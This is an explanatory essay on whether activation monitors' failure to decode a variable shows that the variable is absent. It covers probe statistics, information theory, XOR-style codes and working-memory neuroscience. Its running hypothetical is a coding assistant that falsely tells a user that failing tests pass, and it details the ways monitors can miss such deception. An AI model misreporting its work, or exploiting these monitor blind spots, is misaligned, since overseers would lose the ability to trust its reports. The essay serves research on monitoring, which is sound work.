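# Can monitors treat undecodable activations as evidence that information is absent?

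## What a failed readout leaves open

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads an AI model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, while the model runs. It raises an alarm when they resemble activations that accompanied something unwanted in its training data, such as a lie or a request for help with a cyberattack. These monitors need little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. Google DeepMind already uses them in public versions of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

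An alarm from a monitor is some evidence that the unwanted thing is there. Silence is much harder to interpret, and so is a null result, where a classifier trained to predict a variable from the activations does no better than chance. The variable may be absent, or it may be present in a place or form that this classifier can't detect, and may even affect what the model does.

Suppose a coding assistant runs a set of software tests, receives a log showing three failures, and tells the user that all tests pass. The monitor is supposed to flag reports that the assistant knows to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model makes while believing it false. It counts a model as believing something if any one of three conditions holds: the context contains clear evidence for it, the model asserts it once someone removes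 a pressure to say the opposite, or the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. The assistant meets the first condition because the test log is in its context, but a model can have a log in its context without using it.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens'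 values. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, point out that attention is the only step that makes one token's vector depend on another's. The second operation, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

Both operations add their output to the vector already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

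This running sum is the residual stream, and most probes read it. Every token position has its own stream, so an activation belongs to a particular layer and position.

To write text, the model predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. It stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When the assistant writes "all tests pass", the vector at that position need not contain the three failures, because later tokens can still fetch them from the cached entries for the log. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) explains that the cached keys and values are functions of the residual stream at the tokens they came from. Information in the cache is therefore information at an earlier position. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that define all these operations, so they stay the same from prompt to prompt while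 the activations change.

### From a probe's score to an alarm

A linear probe takes the activation vector *h* at one layer and position, multiplies each entry by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function. To train the probe, researchers run labelled transcripts through the model, record the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. They then test the probe on transcripts it has not seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends also training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's success is not evidence about the activations.

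Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on up to 153,000 transcripts. They often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and use the difference between the two scores. Subtracting cancels anything in the transcript that shifts both scores equally.

A monitor adds a threshold. The one that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* scores every token and flags the conversation at the first score above the line, and they set the line so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would cross it. (Their classifier is a small recurrent network, so each score also reflects earlier tokens.)

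At a given threshold, a monitor has a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, so a monitor that flags 80 of 100 knowingly false reports has a sensitivity of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, so a monitor that flags 20 of 1,000 honest reports has a false positive rate of 2%. Raising the threshold can lower both but cannot raise either.

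AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If two false reports score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the false report scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a value of 0.1 would mean the score is informative but its sign is reversed. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 18.9% of the cases at a 1% false positive rate. Operators need strict thresholds because false alarms accumulate over repeated readings. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per reading becomes about a 40% chance of at least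 one false alarm over ten independent readings of one harmless task.

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a monitor's silence supports the absence of its target. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) use it in *Replication of null results* to distinguish evidence of absence from absence of evidence. The monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate stays silent on 98% of honest reports and 20% of knowingly false ones, so its silence favours honesty by a factor of 0.98/0.20, or 4.9. If one report in ten is knowingly false, silence raises the odds of honesty from 9 to 1 to 44 to 1. With 20% sensitivity, the factor is about 1.2 and the odds rise only to 11 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on sensitivity, which can be measured only with positive controls,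 cases in which the target is known to be present. These controls must also resemble the case at hand.

### Six explanations of a null result

Suppose a probe, trained and tested on many such reports, scores honest and knowingly false ones alike. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy does not justify. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that a claim about linear readability is meaningful only for a stated model, location, feature and set of inputs. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same caution to experiments that alter a model's internals. A negative result supports only "not established", and only for that intervention at that site and strength. At least six different situations would produce the assistant's null result.

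The simplest possibility is that the variable is nowhere in the system. The assistant may have written "all tests pass" because such reports usually end that way, without the network representing any conflict with the log. The definition above would still label the report a knowing falsehood, since the log is in the context. The probe's failure to detect one would then count as an error, even though the network contained nothing for it to find.

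The variable may instead be somewhere the probe does not read. A probe on the report's last token covers one position, while information about the failures may stay at the log's positions until a later token uses it. The probe may also read the wrong layer. Lee and colleagues cite a study of truthfulness, sycophancy and four other properties in which linear probes worked best at the 15th of 28 layers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers rather than relying on one. Information stored in the weights is harder to detect. If the developer had trained the assistant to inflate every test result, that disposition would be the same for every prompt. A probe learns from differences between activations, so it would have nothing to contrast until some input triggered the disposition or someone compared the assistant with another model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that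 gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, though only one was lying. Their highest-capacity probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

A readout can also fail because it is taken too early. When the log arrives, there is no report yet to contradict it. Even after the report, the network may represent the log's result and its own claim separately and compare them only when a later token requires it. A question about truthfulness plausibly prompts that comparison. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, the harm score starts near zero and climbs over 19 tokens as a request unfolds, so a reading at the first of those tokens would have found nothing.

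The variable may also be present in a form the decoder cannot read. For example, a network might store a log's result as +1 or −1 along one direction and a report's claim about it as +1 or −1 along another, so that the report is false when the signs differ. If the four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a decoder that multiplies them classifies every report correctly. But the network may never have made the comparison that this decoder makes, so it is unclear whether the network itself represents the report as false. Barez and colleagues raise this concern about complex probes in general, which may show only that a property can be computed from the activations. A better decoder therefore doesn't settle whether the first probe failed because of the variable's form or because of timing. That depends on what the network's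 later layers do with the two numbers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found similar failures in real networks. Of its 72 pairings of a model with a task, five could be decoded only by a small nonlinear network and five by none of the decoders tried.

A probe may fail because of its training set. Knowing falsehoods are rare in ordinary use, so there may be few positive examples for fitting a probe with a weight for every entry of a long vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few can be enough. With one to ten positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced, and larger models needed fewer positives. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection of agents' hidden side tasks improved as they added training transcripts, so a null result from a few hundred is weak evidence that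 the information is absent. The labels may also mark the wrong category. If they mark every false report, the positive class mixes lies with honest mistakes, and the probe has to learn a category that the network may not use. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99% accuracy, compared with 62–75% for black and white stones.

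Finally, the trace may be in the right place and form but too weak to detect. If the false sentence takes up 10 tokens of a 2,000-token report and the monitor averages its score over all of them, a shift of 4 units at those 10 tokens changes the average by only 0.02. Ordinary variation between reports can easily be larger than that. To counter this kind of dilution in long prompts, Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

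### Why brain recordings bear on this

For the assistant, the first explanation, that the information is nowhere in the system, is hard to rule out, because a false report does not prove that anything in the network represented it as false. Memory research can rule it out more easily. In a working-memory task, a person sees something briefly, remembers it through a delay while it is out of sight, and then answers a question about it. An accurate answer shows that the information was somewhere in the brain throughout the delay, even if a decoder failed to find it in the recordings. This rules out the first explanation, but the other five remain possible.

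*A minimal model of working memory in neural systems and neuromorphic circuits* describes the original experiments, in which monkeys saw a stimulus and answered after a delay. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired at a raised rate throughout the delay. Remembering therefore seemed to consist of sustained activity, but later studies found delays without it.

Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, recorded 30 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses scalp electrodes to measure the small voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce. Each person saw two coloured discs one after the other, then a number indicating which colour to report, then a brief white disc, with gaps of 900 milliseconds in between. They then chose the colour on a 360-degree wheel. Their answers were on average 18.3 degrees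 from the right colour, so they did remember it. Yet a decoder could find neither colour in the voltages after the number appeared, though it found both after the white disc flashed. For much of the delay, the strength of the alpha rhythm, a wave of roughly ten cycles a second, carried the colour to be reported, so the recording still contained that colour when the decoder could not find it in the raw voltages.

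Weak signals and badly placed sensors explain more failed readouts in EEG experiments than they would in an AI model, because EEG picks up a blurred sum from outside the skull, whereas an engineer can record every activation in a network exactly. The explanation that has drawn the most attention in neuroscience applies better to AI. On this account, the memory persists without ongoing activity specific to its content, in temporary changes to the connections between nerve cells. Neuroscientists call such a memory activity-silent. A transformer's key-value cache is a rough counterpart because it stores information from earlier tokens that a probe on the current token does not read.

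## What theory says a decoder's failure can prove

Whether a null result supports absence depends partly on what counts as presence. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, supplies the most generous definition. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a variable with two equally likely values has an uncertainty, or entropy, of one bit. The mutual information between a signal X and a variable Y is the average amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

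I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains after seeing X. Suppose half of a coding assistant's reports are false. If its activations fully determine which reports are false, they carry one bit per report about whether it is true. If they allow 90% confidence about each report, they carry about 0.53 bits, and if they are statistically independent of the truth, they carry none.

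The data processing inequality is the theorem that I(t(X); Y) is at most I(X; Y) for any function t, so computation on X can destroy information about Y but cannot add any. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), which presents a method for removing a concept from a network's activations, points out that a model's output therefore cannot carry more information about a variable than the activations it came from. If the assistant's behaviour varies with the failures in its log, its activations must carry information about those failures, even if every probe misses it. Memory researchers make the same inference when they conclude from an accurate answer that the brain held the information. But the theorem applies to everything that later steps read, including the key-value cache, while a probe usually reads only one vector.

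### Information that no efficient decoder can extract

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for limited readers. It starts from a chosen family of decoders, V, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f pays a penalty of −log f[x](y), which is large when f gave the right answer y a low probability after seeing x. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach. The usable information is the improvement over the best the family can do without seeing x at all:

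I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the decoder family V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the usable information is how much a perfectly trained probe improves on always predicting the base rate. If X and Y are independent, the usable information is zero for every family. But zero usable information for one family does not imply independence, because a larger family can sometimes decode the same signal perfectly.

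Encrypted text is the extreme case. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, under a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out either text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. Yet a language-processing program can predict the topic from the plain text but get almost nothing from the ciphertext. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot create mutual information. Deep networks do something similar when they turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use, which is one reason a probe may fail at one layer and succeed at a later one. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, activations could hold a concept in encrypted form. Efficient decoders cannot rule that out, however many of them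 fail, so decoding alone can never prove that information is absent in Shannon's sense.

Estimates of usable information from a limited sample are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the error that depends on the number of examples and the complexity of the decoder family. For a yes-or-no variable with equally frequent answers, usable information is at most 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the decoders never give either answer a probability below 5%, the bound for 10,000 examples is 0.16 nats at 95% confidence, plus a term for the family's complexity. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but an estimate of zero from a few thousand examples does not rule out a weak trace.

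### What the failure of every linear probe proves

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss (the penalty that training minimises) than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the variable. They call this condition linear guardedness. The result holds for all convex losses, including the one researchers normally use to fit a logistic probe.

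If the classes share the same average activation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Within each class, a convex loss averaged over all examples is at least as large as the loss at the average score, and a linear probe's average score is the score of the average activation. The probe therefore does no better than if it gave every example that one score. If the averages differ, some linear probe does beat the best constant guess. A probe whose weights are all zero makes a constant guess, and moving its weights slightly towards the difference between the averages lowers the loss.

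The classes may still differ in every respect except the average. Activations for honest reports could cluster tightly around a point while those for false reports spread widely around the same point, and a decoder that measured distance from that point would separate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore includes nonlinear decoders when testing whether an erased attribute is gone. It also points out that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on new data.

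A linear monitor can work even when honest and false reports have the same average activations. Suppose one activation is always 0 for honest reports, while for false reports it is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, and a logistic probe ends up with a weight of zero and looks useless, because the rare large negative values cancel the common small positive ones in training. But the raw activation has an AUROC of 0.9, and an alarm set at 0.5 would catch 90% of false reports with no false alarms. Few real activations are likely to be so lopsided, but researchers claiming that no linear direction works should check AUROC and sensitivity along several directions, as well as the fitted probe's loss.

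### The exclusive-or example

The network described earlier stores a test log's result and a report's claim as the signs of two activations, h₁ and h₂. If each activation is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other, then every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting whether they match. The opposite variable, whether they differ, is their exclusive or.

| h₁ | h₂ | Match? | Linear score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ | \|h₁ + h₂\| |
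|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | w₁ + w₂ | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −(w₁ + w₂) | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | w₁ − w₂ | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −(w₁ − w₂) | 0 |

For any weights, the two matching cases have scores *a* and −*a*, and the two others have scores *b* and −*b*. Pairing each matching case with each non-matching one gives four pairs. Reversing both signs in a pair reverses which case scores higher, so the matching case scores higher as often as it scores lower, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The average activation is also zero for both classes, as linear guardedness requires. Each activation alone has zero mutual information with the variable, but the two together have one bit.

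A network can easily read this bit with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂), the other computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), and their sum is |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. A single MLP in a transformer has thousands of such units, or smoother versions of them.

A linear score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful at some thresholds. With both weights set to 1, an alarm at scores above 1 goes off only when both activations are +1. It catches half of the matches, raises no false alarms and classifies three cases in four correctly. The AUROC is still 0.5 because the other half of the matches score below every mismatch. A normally trained probe would not find this alarm, because its weights would go to zero.

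A milder version of this occurs in real models on tasks that require comparing two tokens. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested whether probes could detect agreement between tokens in the Pythia language models. Adding one product of two weighted sums to a linear probe raised its AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points across model sizes.

### Language models lose almost nothing of the prompt

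A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard transformer language models have this property with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. Any two different prompts then give different activation vectors at the last token.

The proof treats the distance between the vectors for two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. With the usual smooth components, the squared distance is a real-analytic function, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for instance by making the last position attend to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts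 the same vector. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume in weight space into a set of zero volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The proof has exceptions, such as when two tokens have identical starting vectors. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the final layer was 0.62 apart, far above their cut-off of one millionth. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions when rounding activations to 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. The activations of the hardest prompts to tell apart also moved closer together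 as the context grew.

If the last vector determines the prompt, it also determines everything that follows from the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a 300-digit number. The vector then carries complete information about whether that number is prime, even if the model never tested it. The coding assistant's log and its claim are both in its context, so the vector after the report carries complete information about whether they conflict, whether or not the network ever compared them. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". In Shannon's sense they are right about anything the prompt determines. But that makes presence in this sense too cheap to matter to a monitor, because every function of the prompt has it, including countless ones that play no part in the model's behaviour. (The theorem is silent about facts the prompt leaves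 open, such as whether a user has given their real age.)

Attempts to recover prompts show that information can be present in activations but slow to recover. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the activations at every position of one layer. Starting with the first token, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. It recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes.

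Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model. With 600 search steps per token and 100 candidate tokens, they recovered 35% of ten-token web texts exactly. This rose to 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The activations came from the same model and the same kind of text each time, so the failures at the smaller settings were due to the limited search.

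Recovering the input from the last vector alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct whole inputs from that one vector. For a small Llama model, they identified 34.8% of tokens when the input was 16 tokens long, but only 5.3% at 512 tokens. As a positive control, Badger used networks trained to pack their input into one vector. At 512 tokens, one such transformer's own decoder recovered 43.3% of tokens, and a fresh decoder trained on the transformer's frozen vectors recovered 33.5%. The fresh decoder missed some of the information present, but that shortfall seems too small to explain the 5.3%. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token rarely requires most of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the model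 keep them in an accessible form.

### Three stricter kinds of presence

A monitor needs a narrower definition of information than Shannon's, and three candidates are obvious. A variable may be linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations predicts it. It may be readable by a bounded decoder, one with limited size, training data and compute. Or it may be available to the model's later layers, meaning that their weights can extract and use it.

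| Variable | Mutual information | Linear probe | Small nonlinear decoder | Model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test result stored along its own direction | complete | reads it | reads it | can use it if their weights respond to that direction |
| Whether two stored signs match | complete | misses it | reads it | can use it if they contain units that compare the signs |
| The topic of an encrypted message in the prompt | complete | misses it | misses it | can use it only if the weights contain the key and a way to decrypt |

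A linear probe is the easiest test to run, but it can fail to decode a variable even if the model stores it linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear storage from linear decoding in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a layer gives each feature its own direction and represents an input as the sum of the directions of its active features. There can be many more features than dimensions, in which case the directions overlap and a linear probe for one feature picks up a little of the others. If 100 other active features each contribute 0.02 with the same sign, they add 2 to the reading for a feature whose own contribution is 1. A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by searching for the small set of features that explains the whole vector.

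If a layer stores *m* possible features and at most *k* are active at once, nonlinear decoding requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly as *k* log(*m*/*k*). Garg and colleagues proved that decoding every feature linearly requires at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. For 100 active features, that is about 22 times as many, ignoring unknown constants. A linear probe could therefore miss a feature that only a nonlinear decoder can recover, yet the feature could still respond to steering, since adding its direction to the activations would increase it.

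A bounded decoder's resources limit what it can read, as the prompt-recovery experiments show. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a variable but low usable information. A claim that a bounded decoder found nothing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of decoders, the amount of data and the computing time. Badger, for example, counts a vector as invertible only if training a suitable decoder takes no more than about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

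The later layers matter most for safety because the variable can influence the model's output only through them. As decoders, they can be weaker than a probe in some ways and stronger in others. Their weights are fixed, so they may not use a direction that any probe could read, but they may also contain a key or a procedure that no probe could learn from examples. In the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed linearly readable part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. The model's predictions worsened most when they removed it from layer 11, although earlier research had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

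Belrose and colleagues also state that the decoder family has to be expressive enough relative to the model before failure to decode a variable implies that the model cannot use it. If the family includes everything the remaining layers could compute, has access to all their inputs and is trained on enough data to find its best member, its failure means that the model's output carries no information about the variable either. Linear probes do not meet this condition, since even the next MLP can detect matching signs, which a linear probe cannot. A copy of the remaining layers, retrained to report the variable, would come closer to meeting it.

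### The case for linear probes

Linear probes remain the default partly because many features are linear. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. Their survey lists linear evidence for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is almost certainly true, but a monitor's designer can't use it to predict whether the next feature they look for will be linear.

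The structure of transformers gives some reason to expect them to represent features linearly. Attention applies linear maps to the vectors it moves between tokens, and another linear map turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature read through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context. The proof doesn't cover features that only an MLP extracts, because it assumes that the model reads the feature linearly. Lee and colleagues add that several well-known theorems about linear features apply only to the last layer, while many monitors read the middle ones.

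Saurez and colleagues tested their account by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output map. In some runs the MLP answered about 95% of problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. Random guessing would get about 1%, so the probe recovered some of the information, but it missed most of what the network was using. In other runs the network learned a circular code, and the linear probe succeeded too.

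Intervention results suggest that large models depend on linearly readable information. Belrose and colleagues removed linearly readable part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, the error rose to 3.20, worse than predicting from token frequencies alone, so the procedure may have damaged more than part-of-speech information.

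The other argument for linear probes is that a powerful probe may compute something the model never did. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to measure this risk. A control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes, which did well on both tasks. Other researchers favour richer probes because these give a better estimate of how much information the activations contain.

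As a compromise, Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should be simple and that its results should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two models can give identical outputs even when one's final activations are a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's, and a probe restricted to a few neurons might succeed on one model and fail on the other. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one, and degree two adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough to detect matching signs.

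A simple probe can also succeed too easily, because the network before it may have already expanded the input into nonlinear features. A single ReLU unit with random nonzero weights *u* and *v* on the two signs has an average output of |*u* + *v*|/2 when the signs match and |*u* − *v*|/2 when they don't. These averages always differ, so a linear probe on that unit would beat chance at telling whether the signs match, even in an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates the general effect in a simulation that scrambled two numbers with a fixed random transformation and fed the result to a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

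These worries about capacity apply to positive results. For a null result, a richer probe is preferable because its failure rules out more of the ways a variable could be present, but it also needs more data. On an activation vector with 4,096 entries, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients to fit, and a full second-degree probe has about 8.4 million. If the larger probe fails after training on a few thousand transcripts, lack of data is a likely reason.

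## Brain recordings in which a remembered item disappears

For decades, most neuroscientists assumed that the brain holds an item in working memory by keeping certain neurons firing until it needs the item. This persistent-activity theory rests on recordings of sustained firing in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which began in the 1970s. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) describes a task that became standard. A monkey stares at a central spot while a cue appears briefly somewhere around it, waits a few seconds, and then looks towards where the cue was. The neurons that stay active during the wait each respond most strongly to certain locations, so their firing reflects the remembered location. Damage to the prefrontal cortex impairs the memory.

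In some of the monkey experiments that Stokes reviews, memory-related firing did not last for the whole delay over which the monkey had to remember an item. When the delay always had the same length, the firing sometimes appeared only towards its end. In another experiment, monkeys had to attend to a second location for part of the delay. Firing specific to the remembered location disappeared during the extra task, even on trials that the monkeys went on to get right, and returned once the task was over. These results fit badly with the view that the firing is the memory. If it were, a decoder that read enough of the right neurons should find the item throughout the delay, and a null result would be good evidence that the animal had forgotten it.

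### Items that people set aside

In most memory tasks, people also attend to the item they are remembering, so persistent activity might reflect attention rather than memory. In *Neural Evidence for a Distinction between Short-term Memory and the Focus of Attention*, Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues (2012) separated attention from memory in nine people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. They first trained a classifier on trials in which people remembered one item (a word, a pronounceable nonsense word or a pair of lines). In the main trials, people remembered two items from different categories. After ten seconds, a cue indicated which item the first question would concern. Twelve seconds later, a second cue was equally likely to indicate either item, so people could not safely forget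 the item that the first cue had not indicated.

Before the first cue, the classifier detected both categories. Afterwards, its evidence for the uncued item fell to the level of the category that was not in the trial. When the second cue indicated the previously uncued item, the evidence for it returned. People answered 88% of questions correctly on these switch trials (chance was 50%), so it would usually have been wrong to conclude from the classifier's failure that they had forgotten the item.

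The early detection of both items is a positive control, because it shows that the classifier could detect two items at once. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the period after the cue, in case the uncued item had changed its form, but it also failed to detect that item. They acknowledged that the neurons might have been firing too weakly for fMRI to detect, or storing the item in rhythms to which fMRI is less sensitive. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?* (LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle, 2014) describes a repeat of the experiment with EEG, which detects such rhythms. Evidence for the uncued item again dropped to baseline, by about 1.25 seconds after the cue.

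Both experiments decoded only an item's category, but participants had to remember the particular word or lines. LaRocque, Riggall and colleagues (2016), in *Within-Category Decoding of Information in Different Attentional States in Short-Term Memory*, therefore used only one kind of item, clouds of dots moving in one of three directions. In the seven people whose data they analysed, they could decode the attended direction but not the unattended one. The Bayes factors favouring no trace of the unattended direction over some trace were 3.2 on one type of trial and 4.8 on the other.

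These factors compare absence with a range of possible strengths, from zero to full strength, so they do little to exclude a weak trace. By the study's calculation, the test would have detected a trace half as strong as the attended item's about 76% of the time, and one a quarter as strong only 32% of the time. If the test had a false positive rate of 5%, a miss would favour absence over a half-strength trace by a factor of about 4 (0.95/0.24), and over a quarter-strength trace by a factor of only 1.4 (0.95/0.68).

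The controls were also uneven. On some trials the cue was uninformative and people had to keep both directions ready, but the Bayes factors for presence were 4.45 for one direction and only 1.58 for the other. LaRocque and colleagues also trained a classifier on the two-item trials themselves, to look for the unattended item in a new form anywhere in the brain. The classifier failed to detect even the attended item, so its failure to detect the unattended one is almost no evidence that the item was absent.

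A related experiment tested memory for items that people said they had not seen. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) flashed a square at one of 20 positions, masked it, and recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brain's currents. On trials where people reported seeing nothing, they still picked the exact position 21% of the time after a four-second delay, compared with 5% by chance. During the delay, the square's position could be decoded from sensors at the back of the head if people had seen it, but this decodable activity vanished if they had not.

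### How synapses could hold a memory

*Synaptic theory of working memory* (Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks, 2008) explains how a memory could outlast the firing that created it. When a cue makes a group of neurons fire, calcium builds up at the ends of their outgoing connections. The calcium takes about a second to clear, and until then each new spike releases more transmitter than usual. Meanwhile, the neurons can return to their normal firing rates. If an input later excites the whole network equally, the neurons that took part in the memory drive one another harder than the others do, and they start firing together again. That firing brings in more calcium, which renews the memory.

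In the simplest version, the extra strength decays exponentially:

strength after time *t* = baseline + (initial strength − baseline) × e^(−*t*/τ)

Suppose a synapse normally releases 20% of its available transmitter at each spike, a burst of firing raises this to 80%, and τ is 1.5 seconds. Release would fall to 51% after one second and 28% after three. After twelve seconds, the time between the two cues in the first fMRI experiment, it would be within 0.1 percentage points of 20%. Such a synaptic trace therefore can't explain that experiment unless something refreshes it. Stokes accepts that longer delays presumably need refreshing, either by the network's own rhythms or by deliberate rehearsal. Refreshing is itself activity, so the store would be silent only between refreshes. The refreshes might still be too brief or too weak for a scanner to detect.

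The theory is attractive partly because storing an item in synapses would save much of the energy needed for continuous firing. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and Stokes cites an estimate that spikes and their immediate effects on receiving neurons account for most of that.

A simulation demonstrates that complete silence need not mean an empty network. Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026), in *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, built a network of 2,000 simple neurons whose synapses stay active for a few time steps after a spike. They set off 2% of the neurons once and then left the network alone. In every run they compared, all firing eventually stopped. In some runs it later started again without any input, and the state of the synapses at the first silent moment predicted almost perfectly which runs these would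 be. A decoder given the neurons' activity at that moment would receive 2,000 zeros every time and could predict nothing. A decoder given the whole history of firing could in principle work out the synaptic state, because past spikes had produced it. (The simulated network held no particular item, only a tendency to revive or stay silent.)

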